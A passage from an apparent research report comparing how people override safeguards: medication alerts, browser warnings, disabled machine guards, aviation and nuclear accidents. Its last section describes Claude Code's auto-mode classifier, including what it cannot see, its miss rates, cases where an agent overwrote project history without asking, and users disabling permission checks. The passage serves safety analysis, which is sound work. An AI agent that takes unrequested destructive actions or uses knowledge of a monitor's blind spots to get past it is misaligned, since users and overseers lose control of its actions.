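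The researchers counted a response as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts in the nearly-hard-stop group (57 per cent) and 20 of 148 in the comparison group (14 per cent). After statistical adjustment, the odds of reordering in the nearly-hard-stop group were 0.12 times those in the comparison group (95 per cent confidence interval 0.045 to 0.33).

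The trial ended early, after about six months. According to Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's review board for research on people stopped it because the block had delayed treatment for four patients, two who needed the antibiotic immediately and two who needed warfarin. Penn Medicine reports that none of the four came to harm, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the block "actually hurt people". He may have been counting the delay as a harm.

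At the comparison group's rate, clinicians would have dropped about 26 of the 194 orders, so we estimate that the stop led them to drop roughly 85 more, or about 21 for each delayed treatment. The stop was therefore worthwhile only if one delay did less harm, on average, than 21 prescriptions of the risky combination. The trial measured success by prescribing rather than bleeding, so we can't tell from its results whether that was true. Four delays are also too few to calculate a reliable rate, and some clinicians may have reordered the drug after the ten minutes were over.

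The harm from a hard stop is easier to see than its benefit. The board could identify the patients whose treatment was late, but nobody could identify a patient who would have bled without the stop. The delays were still a good reason for concern, because clinicians already had a way around the block, and an emergency route protects patients only if clinicians can use it quickly enough.

*The Effect of Computerized Alerts* cites the trial as a reason to watch for unintended consequences. The review also found that passive alerts, which do not interrupt the clinician, had positive results in every study it covered. None of those studies was a randomised trial, so passive alerts are not a proven replacement.

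### Browser security warnings

Few web users can judge whether a website is dangerous, whereas doctors can often judge a drug alert. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) studied how people respond to browser warnings, using automatic usage reports from Firefox and Chrome users who had agreed to share their data. They recorded 25.4 million warnings, mostly in May and June 2013. The study covered only warnings that users could dismiss.

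There were three types of warning. Malware warnings were for sites that might install harmful software, and phishing warnings were for sites that try to trick people, for example into giving away a password. Both browsers based these warnings on a Google list of dangerous sites that contained very few errors. SSL warnings appeared when the browser could not confirm a site's identity from its security certificate. An attacker may be intercepting the connection, or the site's owner may have set up the certificate badly, and the browser usually cannot tell which. Akhawe and Felt cite earlier research in which setup mistakes caused false warnings on 20 per cent of the thousand most popular sites that used SSL.

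| Type of warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The figure for SSL warnings in Firefox is the least certain because it comes from people testing a pre-release version. The researchers also had only about 11,000 Firefox SSL warnings across all versions, compared with nearly 17 million for Chrome.

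Users were more likely to obey the kinds of warning that were more often correct, which is consistent with the decision rule. But nearly all malware and phishing warnings were correct, so most people who clicked through them were probably making a mistake.

Many of these decisions were quick. Of the Chrome users who clicked through an SSL warning, 47 per cent did so within 1.5 seconds, while the same share of those who turned back took 3.5 seconds to leave. Users opened the "Help me understand" link on only 1.6 per cent of the warnings. Even a good explanation is therefore unlikely to help most users if it is behind a link.

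Extra clicks did not clearly deter people either. Chrome required two clicks to get past a malware or phishing warning and Firefox only one, yet Chrome's users clicked through more often. In Firefox's three-step SSL warning, 84 per cent of those who took the first two steps also took the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people make a single decision when they see the warning and then carry it out. Google later redesigned Chrome's SSL warning, and more people obeyed it.

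The most common SSL error in Chrome was a certificate from an issuer the browser did not trust. Users clicked through 82 per cent of these warnings but 57 per cent of warnings about expired certificates, and they took less time over the common ones. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as fatigue from seeing the same warning too often. Another possible reason is that Chrome did not remember exceptions, so people saw the warning again when they returned to a site they knew was harmless.

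Technical skill may make people more willing to override a warning. In Firefox, users of Linux, an operating system popular with technical users, clicked through 18 per cent of malware warnings and 35 per cent of phishing warnings, compared with 7 and 9 per cent for Windows users. Linux users may reasonably worry less about malware, because little of it targets their system, but Linux gives no extra protection against phishing, which tricks the person. In Chrome, however, Linux users clicked through fewer malware warnings than Windows users did. The Firefox results are still a reason not to assume that experienced developers will respond better to an AI safeguard than other people.

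How much a safeguard blocks may also affect how often people override it. Weekly click-through rates for Chrome's malware warnings ranged from 11 to 25 per cent, which Akhawe and Felt think depended on which sites were on the malware list. If a well-known site loaded an advertisement from a dangerous source, Chrome blocked the whole page, and users who trusted the site may not have believed the warning. Firefox blocked only the dangerous part and showed no warning, so its users had nothing to override. Similarly, an AI safeguard could block one command and let the agent continue if the remaining steps are safe without it.

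### Why some websites allow no override

W3C's *Strict Transport Security*, a draft web standard from 2009, lets a website tell browsers to treat errors in its secure connection as fatal, so the user has no direct way to continue. This is meant to stop people from accidentally weakening their own security. The final standard, *HTTP Strict Transport Security* (Hodges, 2012), also has a provision headed "No User Recourse".

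The site's owner is better placed to make this decision than the visitor. The owner knows that the site should have a valid certificate and can fix the problem if it does not. A visitor sees only that something is wrong and often decides within a couple of seconds. A false alarm may keep visitors away until the owner fixes the error, but that is usually less harmful than giving a bank password to an attacker.

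In 2013, Chrome came with a list of sites for which it enforced such rules, including Google, PayPal and Twitter. Akhawe and Felt found that users could not bypass 20 per cent of Chrome's SSL warnings, compared with 1 per cent of Firefox's. Someone Chrome had blocked could therefore have tried the same site in Firefox, which might have let them through. They did not measure how many people did this.

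### Disabled machine guards

Factory machines have guards, such as fences, covers and doors, that keep people away from moving parts. Many doors have a switch that stops the machine when someone opens the door. This is a hard stop, but workers can get around it by disabling the guard.

In 2004, Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues asked 940 people how common it was for workers to disable the guards on machines, in a study for Germany's accident insurers (*Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, 2006). About two-thirds of the respondents were inspectors or company safety specialists. The average estimate was that workers had disabled 37 per cent of guards, which Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth (2006), in *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines*, divide into 14 per cent permanently disabled and 23 per cent temporarily. These figures are opinions rather than counts, and the companies'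 own safety specialists gave a lower estimate of just under a third.

The researchers also examined 202 actual cases in metalworking firms, which inspectors had found on routine visits or staff had pointed out to them. According to the full German report from DGUV, the accident insurers' umbrella organisation, 23 per cent of operators said that disabling the guard made work faster, 12 per cent that it let them see the process, and 8 per cent that it helped them clear faults. For roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the machines where workers had disabled a guard for automatic running or setting up, there was no safe way to do the work with the guard active. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) likewise attributes disabled guards to machines that lack safe ways to set up, adjust and troubleshoot them.

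After finishing the task that required disabling a guard, workers left it disabled for automatic running in 69 per cent of cases, although they could usually have restored it quickly. On a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), operators rated the added danger from a disabled guard at 2.5 on average, while inspectors rated it at 4.2. The report suggests that operators come to believe a disabled guard is safe because on most days nothing happens. Twenty-seven accidents and 13 near-accidents had occurred on the 202 machines, though the disabled guards did not necessarily cause them all.

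Supervisors often knew that a guard had been disabled. In nearly 60 per cent of the cases, the firm tolerated it, and in about 14 per cent the operators were expected to disable the guard. In 19 cases, the manufacturer's service staff had shown the firm how to do it. According to the report, disabling a guard also hides the problem that led to it. As long as the workaround lets people clear faults, nobody complains to the person who bought the machine, and the manufacturer does not learn that the design needs to change.

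DGUV repeated the question in an online survey of 839 people, mostly safety specialists, between 2020 and 2022. According to DGUV's *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen*, respondents estimated that workers disabled guards on 27 per cent of machines, permanently on 10 per cent and temporarily on 17 per cent. The new survey counted machines instead of guards and covered all industries, so comparing it with the earlier survey does not prove that the practice has declined. But 57 per cent of respondents thought it had become less common over the previous ten years. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe, reports an estimate of about 10,000 injuries a year from disabled guards.

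About half of the respondents said a supervisor had known of at least one case of someone disabling a guard. These firms had more disabled guards and more accidents than firms where supervisors did not tolerate the practice.

| | Supervisors had tolerated it | Supervisors had not tolerated it |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with disabled guards, temporarily or permanently | 33% | 22.9% |
| Machines with permanently disabled guards | 10.9% | 5.7% |
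| Firms with an accident caused by a disabled guard | 36.8% | 17.9% |

Tolerance may encourage workers to disable guards, but badly designed machines could also lead to both the tolerance and the disabling. Respondents who know more about what happens on the factory floor may also report more of both. Otto (2022), in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, nevertheless calls supervisors the best protection until every workplace has guards that are easy to use and impossible to disable. Workers whose machines cannot be set up safely with the guard on would need a different machine or a safe mode for that task, because stricter supervision alone would not help them.

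### When removing the override prevents harm

Removing the override works best when the person being blocked knows less about the danger than whoever set the rule. A website's owner knows whether its certificate should be valid, so there is little benefit in letting the visitor decide. In the Philadelphia trial, the hospital had set a sensible general rule, but the doctor knew which patient could not wait. A general rule cannot anticipate all such cases, so someone who knows the details has to be able to lift the stop in time.

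The harm from a needless stop matters too. Someone who cannot open a website usually loses some time, but a patient who does not get warfarin may develop a clot, so making a stop on a warfarin order harder to override could replace one medical danger with another. Stopping an AI agent that is writing a report due next week would mostly lose time, while stopping one halfway through repairing a hospital's computer system may cause serious harm.

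A hard stop can also move harm elsewhere if people can bypass it. Suppose people obey 70 per cent of the correct warnings from a soft stop. A hard stop that catches the same hazards protects better only if people have bypassed it for fewer than 30 per cent of those hazards. Assuming the 2004 estimates were typical, the hard stop would protect better if only the permanently disabled guards (14 per cent) were off when a hazard arose, but worse if the temporarily disabled ones (another 23 per cent) were off too. The second case is plausible because workers often disable guards to clear faults or adjust the machine, when they may have to reach close to moving parts.

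Circumvention can also endanger people who did not choose it. A web user who clicks through a warning mainly risks their own data, but a machine with a disabled guard can injure the next worker who uses it. In 5 per cent of the German cases, the operators did not know that the guard was disabled. People have also disabled train protection systems and turned off permission prompts in AI coding tools, which can put others at risk.

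Users blocked by an AI safeguard may switch to another model, as Hugging Face's staff did. A company can remove the override from its own service but cannot stop users from continuing elsewhere, perhaps with weaker safeguards. A block with no override still prevents harm if the other model is less capable of the dangerous task or if switching takes enough effort to deter most people. Legitimate users would have less reason to leave if someone who could lift the block reviewed their case quickly.

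### What override counts cannot show

How often people override warnings does not show how often they are right to do so. Firefox users clicked through only 7 per cent of malware warnings, but nearly all of those warnings were correct, so most of the overrides were probably mistakes. Clinicians at one hospital overrode 92 per cent of interaction alerts, but many of those alerts may not have mattered, so most of the overrides may have been good decisions.

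The rate also depends on what the software records. Akhawe and Felt imagine a user who sees warnings on two websites, leaves the first and visits the second nine times. For the same behaviour, Chrome would count nine overrides in ten warnings, or 90 per cent, while Firefox would remember the first exception and count one override in two warnings, or 50 per cent. A coding agent that retries a blocked command could similarly distort the figures if its software counts each retry as a separate stop.

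Override figures can look better than they should when people circumvent safeguards. If workers disable every guard in a factory, the guards never stop a machine and there is nothing to override. A fall in overrides could therefore mean that people trust a safeguard more, that it has become more accurate, or that they have switched it off. Distinguishing these explanations requires first checking whether the safeguard still works.

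Reviewers can answer some of these questions by judging individual cases, but only if they examine the stops people obeyed as well as those they overrode. Otherwise they will miss cases where obeying a stop caused harm. They should judge each decision by what the operator could have known at the time, preferably without knowing the outcome, because a reckless override can cause no damage and a reasonable one can end badly. For AI agents, a reviewer could safely replay a random sample of blocked actions, including those the operator abandoned.

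## Accident investigations

Counts of overrides rarely show why a person overrode a safeguard. Accident investigators can often work this out for a single event from instrument and voice recordings, and sometimes from the operators' testimony. At Three Mile Island, Überlingen, Buffalo and Wootton Bassett, operators defeated or contradicted an automatic intervention that was right. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the intervention was wrong and the pilots needed to defeat it.

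### Emergency cooling at Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps stopped feeding water to a reactor's steam generators at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down within seconds, but its fuel kept producing heat and still needed cooling. A relief valve had opened to release pressure, as designed, and then stuck open. Cooling water escaped through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

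Two minutes into the Three Mile Island accident, emergency pumps started automatically and injected about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. About two and a half minutes later, an operator shut one pump down and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. Much of the core was later exposed above the water and severely damaged. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with a valve stuck open, if the operators had not reduced the flow.

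The operators reduced the flow of water into the system because they thought it held too much. They judged the amount by the level in the pressurizer, a tank of water and steam that keeps the reactor's cooling water under pressure. The level was rising, and they had been trained not to let the tank fill, because a full system is hard to control and may suffer damage. The level was a good guide in normal operation, but as the pressure fell, water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam pushed more water into the pressurizer. The level therefore kept rising while the reactor lost water.

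The operators also wrongly believed that the relief valve had closed, because a light on the control panel showed that it had received the signal to close. The pipe below the valve was hot, which should have revealed that the valve was open, and an emergency procedure treated 200°F as a sign of this. But an earlier, small leak had kept the pipe at around that temperature for some time, so the shift supervisor dismissed the high readings. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones.

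The falling pressure was the best evidence that the pumps were needed. The operators noticed it, but they had never seen a high water level together with low pressure, either at the plant or in a simulator. It took them hours to recognise the loss of water.

Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake in September 1977. A relief valve stuck open, and they interfered with the emergency cooling when the pressurizer level rose. The reactor was running at only 9 per cent power, and someone closed off the leak after about 20 minutes, so no serious harm followed. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, wrote a memo urging the company to give operators clear instructions. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, he wrote it 13 months before the accident, and it led to no new instructions.

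### Conflicting orders over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft approached each other at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Their collision avoidance systems worked correctly, issuing instructions to move in opposite directions. The Boeing's crew complied, but the Tupolev's crew followed an air traffic controller instead. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board. The times in this table come from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German accident investigation agency.

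| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | Controller starts telling the crew to descend quickly | |
| 36 | TCAS orders a climb as the pilot begins to descend | TCAS orders a descent |
| 34 | | Crew begins to descend |
| 33 | Copilot points out the order to climb; the commander replies that the controller is guiding them down | |
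| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction to descend | |
| 22 | | TCAS orders a faster descent |
| 13 | | Crew reports its descent; the controller does not hear |
| 8 | TCAS orders a faster climb | |

The controller gave his instruction seven seconds before TCAS issued the order to climb, so the Tupolev's crew had already accepted a different solution. The controller spoke urgently and mentioned the other aircraft, which suggested that he understood the situation. He then repeated the instruction. The BFU considers it understandable that the commander thought his decision was correct, and assumes that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

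The commander may not have known that TCAS normally gives the other aircraft the opposite order. His crew had taken a TCAS course but had not practised responding to its orders in a simulator. One passage in the Tupolev's operating manual prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS order, but another called air traffic control the basic system for avoiding collisions and described TCAS as an aid when the crew had no contact with a controller.

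The crew could see the other aircraft's lights but could not tell from them what it was about to do. The controller also wrongly told them it was ahead on their right, and the copilot said in the cockpit that it was on the left.

The controller did not know about the TCAS orders. He was alone at two workstations because his colleague was resting, a practice his employer had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had turned off the screen alert that would have warned him roughly two and a half minutes before the collision. He had also spent time trying to phone another airport on a line that did not work. He gave his instruction at least a minute too late to keep the aircraft properly separated. Once the Tupolev's crew had acknowledged it, he thought he had solved the problem and turned to another flight.

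### How the rule on conflicting orders changed

Before the collision, countries disagreed about whether pilots should follow TCAS or the air traffic controller when the two conflicted. Albright (2012), in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, writes that US rules told pilots to follow TCAS, while those of ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, did not cover such conflicts. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that national regulators and equipment manufacturers had interpreted the ambiguous ICAO rules differently.

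A worse disaster had nearly happened 17 months earlier, in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft carrying 677 people almost collided in what Albright describes as nearly identical circumstances.

ICAO changed its procedures in November 2003. Pilots must now follow a resolution advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. A controller who learns that a crew is responding to an advisory must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over. Engineers later revised the TCAS software so that it reverses its advisories more readily when one aircraft moves the wrong way.

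TCAS has priority because it coordinates its orders to the two aircraft, and a controller may not know what those orders are. According to FlightGlobal, the BFU described following TCAS orders as the only procedure the system's design allows.

Even with a clear rule, a crew may go back to the controller's instructions. According to a summary of a Swiss investigation that Squawk7777 (2013) reposted on a pilots' forum, one crew in a near-collision close to Bern in June 2011 followed its TCAS order at first but then switched to the controller's instructions. The aircraft passed within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally.

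### The stick pusher on Colgan Air 3407

On 12 February 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop slowed too much as it approached Buffalo, New York. The aircraft had a stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and a stick pusher, which moves the column forward to lower the nose if the aircraft comes closer to stalling. In a stall, the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. FlightGlobal reports that pilots can overpower the pusher, which makes it a soft stop.

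When the shaker went off, the captain pulled the column back, and the aircraft stalled. The pusher activated three times, and he pulled against it each time. All 49 people on board and one person on the ground died, according to *Bombardier DHC-8-400*, a case study by the US Federal Aviation Administration.

The pilots had enough information to see the danger. According to the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, a red and black bar on the speed display marks speeds that are too low, and the shaker activates when the aircraft slows to the top of the bar. Neither pilot noticed in time that the aircraft was nearing the bar. They had also set a switch for icy conditions that makes the shaker activate at a speed 20 knots higher than usual, and the NTSB found that they did not consider this switch when the warning came. The early warning gave them extra time, but a warning at a speed that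 normally seems safe could surprise a pilot who has forgotten the switch.

The captain died, so his reasoning can only be inferred. The NTSB concluded that his response did not match his training and was consistent with startle and confusion, and that he did not recognise the pusher's action as a proper part of stall recovery. Airlines at that time taught pilots to recover at the first warning while losing as little height as possible. That training may have led him to see a device that forced the nose down near the ground as part of the emergency.

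The crash shows that a person at the controls can keep resisting a safeguard even after it has acted correctly several times in a row. It does not show that startle alone would make a well-prepared pilot fight a stick pusher, because the official report, NTSB's *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010), also examines fatigue, stall training and the captain's history of training problems.

### The disabled brake protection at Wootton Bassett

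On 7 March 2015, a charter train hauled by a steam locomotive passed a red signal at Wootton Bassett Junction in England and stopped across the tracks. Another train had cleared the junction less than a minute before. Nobody was hurt.

The locomotive had two automatic protections. One sounds a warning before a speed restriction or a signal that is not green, and applies the brakes if the driver does not acknowledge the warning in time. The other brakes a train that approaches a red signal too fast. On the way to the junction, the driver was late to acknowledge a warning about a temporary speed restriction, and the brakes came on. The rules required the crew to let the train stop and speak to the signaller, but the driver and fireman cancelled the braking after the train had slowed by about 8 miles an hour. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch found that this also left both systems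 unable to apply the brakes afterward.

The next signal indicated that the driver should prepare to stop. He acknowledged its warning but did not slow enough, and the system that should have slowed the train could no longer do so. When he saw the red signal, it was too late to stop before the junction.

The crew probably knew why the brakes had come on, and may have seen no danger in a late response to a speed warning. Stopping would also have delayed the train and required an explanation. Even if they were right about that intervention, they had removed the protection against a different hazard they had not yet reached. A developer takes a similar risk by turning off all of an agent's permission checks to get past one block that seems needless.

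The crew did not need to settle whether the braking was necessary, because a stopped train was safe and the signaller could have helped.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two 737 MAX crashes are the strongest evidence against a rule that operators should always comply. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 157. In both, a system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that the nose was dangerously high.

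Boeing had added MCAS to make the aircraft handle more like earlier 737s when the nose was high. It adjusted the horizontal tail, which pilots could also do with switches on the control column. The aircraft had a sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time. If a pilot used the switches to correct the tail, MCAS could start again a few seconds later. Two other switches cut off electric power to the tail adjustment and so disabled MCAS, but pilots then had to adjust the tail by turning a wheel by hand.

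The Lion Air pilots had never heard of MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals. The captain's stick shaker vibrated from take-off, and the two pilots' displays disagreed about speed and altitude. Neither pilot used the cutoff switches. The captain reversed MCAS's adjustments to the tail more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small, and the aircraft dived.

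A different crew had flown the same aircraft the night before with the same fault. With a third pilot in the cockpit, they recognised that something was moving the tail, used the cutoff switches and landed safely at their destination. But their written report did not mention the stick shaker or the switches, so the next crew did not learn what had worked.

After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA told pilots to respond to this fault with an existing procedure that included the cutoff switches. The Ethiopian crew used the switches, but the engines were still at take-off power and the aircraft was flying so fast that the pilots could not turn the trim wheel by hand. After they restored electric power, MCAS activated again and the aircraft crashed about six minutes after take-off. US and French investigators later argued that the Ethiopian report gave too little weight to the crew's handling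 of engine power and speed. Even so, the crash shows that pilots may know about an override and use it but still be unable to recover.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, attribute the weak checking of MCAS to business pressure. They write that Boeing offered regulators the system's good record on a military tanker as sufficient evidence, although the MAX version had important differences that Boeing did not explain to pilots. One difference was that only the tanker's version compared two sensors. Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond to a mistaken activation within seconds, but did not test their responses with all the other alarms a failed sensor would cause.

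### Could the crews have told the cases apart?

For Colgan's captain and the two MAX captains, the control column shook, and then an automatic system acted to lower the nose. The Colgan captain should have let it do so, but the MAX crews had to stop it.

Pilots could have distinguished the cases by the aircraft's speed. On the Colgan flight, the speed had fallen into the marked danger range, and no instrument contradicted the warning. On the MAX flights, the shaker started at about the moment of take-off and only on the captain's side, while the aircraft was climbing at high engine power and the first officer's instruments showed no sign of a stall. A pilot who compared the two sides could have concluded that the captain's sensor was faulty, and the crew on the night before the Lion Air crash did identify the faulty side.

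But this comparison can take minutes in a cockpit full of alarms, though it takes only a few seconds in an office. Lion Air's aircraft also lacked a working alert for disagreement between the two sensors, because Boeing's software had wrongly made the alert depend on an optional display. A crew that identified the faulty sensor would still have needed to connect it with the movement of the tail, which was hard without knowing that MCAS existed.

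Disagreement between instruments alone does not justify an override either. Instruments also seemed to disagree at Three Mile Island, where operators should have left the safeguard running. When the evidence conflicts, the harm from a needless intervention may be easier to judge than the chance that the hazard is real.

| Case | Evidence that the intervention was right | Evidence that it was wrong | Likely harm if it had been needless |
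|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Falling pressure, hot drain pipe | High water level, valve light | Equipment damage, poor pressure control |
| Überlingen | The TCAS order and traffic display | The controller's instruction | Leaving the assigned altitude |
| Colgan Air | Low speed | None that was reliable | Some loss of height |
| Wootton Bassett | The late response to a warning | No visible danger | Delay |
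| 737 MAX | One sensor and the alarms it caused | The other side's instruments, a normal climb | Loss of the aircraft |

In the first four cases, complying would probably have done limited harm even if the intervention had been unnecessary, so the operators could have complied without resolving their doubts. On the MAX flights, complying for long would have destroyed the aircraft. Under the decision rule, the pilots should therefore have complied only if the intervention was more likely right than wrong. They had growing evidence that it was wrong.

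An operator can sometimes notice this harm as it develops. The 737 MAX crews could feel the plane's nose going down and had to pull harder to keep it up. But the Colgan captain could also feel the plane's nose going down, so this sign is useful only alongside an independent check such as airspeed.

### Partial checks, surprise and normal workarounds

The operators at Three Mile Island checked whether the emergency cooling was needed, but they mistakenly relied on a check that failed in the conditions they faced. The Tupolev's crew likewise had the other aircraft in sight but could not tell what it would do next. Reading over an AI agent's blocked command can be just as misleading.

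Operators can also mistake a repeated intervention for new evidence of danger. MCAS activated repeatedly, each time relying on the same faulty sensor. An AI classifier that misreads a file may similarly block every retry, and ten blocks are then little better evidence of danger than one. The operator would learn more from a review by someone with different evidence.

A rule about which of two conflicting orders to follow is most useful if the operator learned it beforehand. The Tupolev's crew had 36 seconds after the TCAS order, too little time to reconcile the passages in their manual. A developer who receives an instruction to stop from a safeguard and an instruction to continue from a manager usually has longer, but still needs to know who has the authority to decide. The aviation rule does not apply directly to AI safeguards, because they do not usually coordinate two parties as TCAS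 does.

Safeguards surprised both the Colgan captain and the Lion Air crew, and neither recognised the intervention, which was correct in the first case and incorrect in the second. Even designers who expect operators to override a safeguard when necessary therefore cannot assume that an operator will work out what it is doing the first time it acts.

Some of the warning signs had become part of ordinary work. The leaking valve at Three Mile Island had made high temperatures seem normal, and the air traffic company in Zurich had long accepted that one controller would work alone at night. The danger in each case appeared only when a second problem occurred, so months without an accident were weak evidence of safety.

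### Selection and hindsight

Accident reports are much better at showing how a failure happened than how often such failures happen. Investigators choose cases by outcome, so a harmless override may leave no record. In EUROCONTROL's year of radar data, pilots did not respond or went the opposite way after roughly 90 of the collision-avoidance orders scored by Method B, and none of these encounters ended in a collision. Someone who read only about Überlingen would greatly overestimate the danger of disobeying a single order, though not the danger of routinely disobeying orders.

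This selection of cases also underrepresents successful overrides. The crew that landed the faulty Lion Air aircraft is well known only because the aircraft crashed the next day. Other operators may have overridden faulty safeguards without anyone writing about it, so finding four cases in which operators wrongly resisted a safeguard and only one in which the safeguard was faulty does not show that safeguards are usually right.

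Hindsight makes the correct evidence stand out. Readers now know that pressure mattered more than water level at Three Mile Island, but the operators saw both among more than 100 alarms. The engineer's memo about Davis-Besse also looks decisive now. A reader would need to know how many similar warnings the company had received, and how many proved unimportant, to judge whether it was careless to neglect the memo.

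Investigators can reduce this bias by reconstructing what each person knew at each moment, as BFU did for the Tupolev's crew. They can also consider what would have happened if one decision had been different. The finding that uninterrupted cooling would have saved the reactor depends on physics, so it does not require a sample of similar accidents. Claims about what a person would have done are less certain. BFU's view that the Tupolev's crew would have obeyed TCAS without the controller's instruction is plausible, but no one can test it.

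After an accident involving an AI system, investigators would need a record of the agent's commands and of the notice and evidence the operator saw. Without that record, investigators could easily judge the operator by information that appeared only later.

### Blame and the moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. This protects the system and the organisations behind it.

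Kroll and colleagues quote Elish on Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. She argues that certification covers the autopilot and the pilots separately but not how they work together. If nothing the autopilot did counts as a failure under its certification, only the pilots are left to blame.

Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* applies the idea to a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and the safety driver was streaming a television programme. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. The driver had some control, since a person watching the road might have braked. But Uber had asked her to watch a mostly reliable machine for long periods and react at once when it failed, which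 people do badly.

The idea best fits the Lion Air pilots, because Boeing had not told them about the system they were fighting. The operators at Three Mile Island made the decisive mistake, but the President's Commission on the accident refused to treat "operator error" as the fundamental cause, because the operators' training, procedures and control room had all made the mistake likely. The idea least fits the train crew at Wootton Bassett, because they had a clear rule, time to follow it and full control over whether to disable the protection. A court gave the driver a suspended prison sentence and fined the company that ran the train.

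Official findings do not always determine whom people blame. According to FlightGlobal, the BFU's report on the Überlingen collision directed its widest criticism at Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company. But in 2004, a man whose family died in the collision killed the controller who had been on duty.

Expected blame may also affect the operator's decision. Htin describes social workers who use software to predict risks to children. Others blame them for ignoring the data if they override the software and a tragedy follows, or for enforcing its bias if they follow it and it discriminates. An operator who cannot verify a stop triggered by an AI safeguard may be in the same position, and may choose to comply or override based on which is easier to defend afterward. That depends on whether the organisation punishes accidents or delays more severely.

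## Data and reports from AI coding agents and chat models

The makers of AI agents can record what an operator sees and does as it happens, whereas accident investigators have to reconstruct it afterward. Anthropic and OpenAI have published some of their data, but the figures mostly show how often people let an agent act. Very few show how people respond after a safeguard stops the agent.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

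In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier from the earlier worked examples approves or blocks most commands, so users rarely have to give permission. Anthropic made this mode the default for new sessions on several subscription plans in August 2026.

According to Anthropic, the agent can read files and edit those in the user's project without a check by the classifier, because reading changes nothing and the user can review the edits later. The classifier, a language model, checks shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. In a fast first stage, it answers only yes or no and is instructed to block if in doubt. If it flags the action, it goes over the same material again, reasoning step by step before it answers.

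The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that they cannot lead the classifier to approve something dangerous, and the contents because an attacker may have planted instructions in them. The classifier therefore lacks some evidence that the user may have. For example, if the agent tries to delete a job by its number, the classifier cannot check whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

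| Test | Actions tested | Error rate, first stage alone | Error rate, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions from Anthropic employees' sessions (share blocked) | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions from real sessions (share missed) | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data (share missed) | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but increases the number of dangerous actions that get through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a proposed change, and the agent might overwrite the project's history to do so. The user would know they had not meant this, but the agent would go ahead without asking them.

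When Claude Code blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. The agent may look for one on its own or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code stops the agent and goes back to asking the user for approval. If there is no user interface, the program ends.

If false alarms were independent, they would rarely trigger these limits. At a rate of 0.4 per cent, an agent would need about 5,000 harmless actions to accumulate 20. But if the classifier misjudges one step, it may also block the agent's next two attempts at it. A user who then takes over cannot tell from the number of blocks whether the agent kept trying something dangerous or the classifier kept making the same mistake.

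Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending a company's code or passwords to an outside site. Users who still want to take one of these actions have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

### What people approve

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts, compared with 93 per cent in its March figures. But users rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented for approval.

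Anthropic suspects that many users approve prompts out of habit. The approval rate alone does not prove this, because nearly all the commands may have been harmless. The comparison with plans suggests that people who approve almost every command still read some of what the agent shows them, although they may reject a plan because it is clumsy or too ambitious rather than because they think it is dangerous.

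Many users avoid the permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62 per cent of users had used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. In June, about half of active command-line users had written their own standing permissions for shell commands, and this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these permissions were broad enough to allow almost any command. Auto mode ignores the broadest permissions while it is on, so the classifier still checks the commands they would have allowed.

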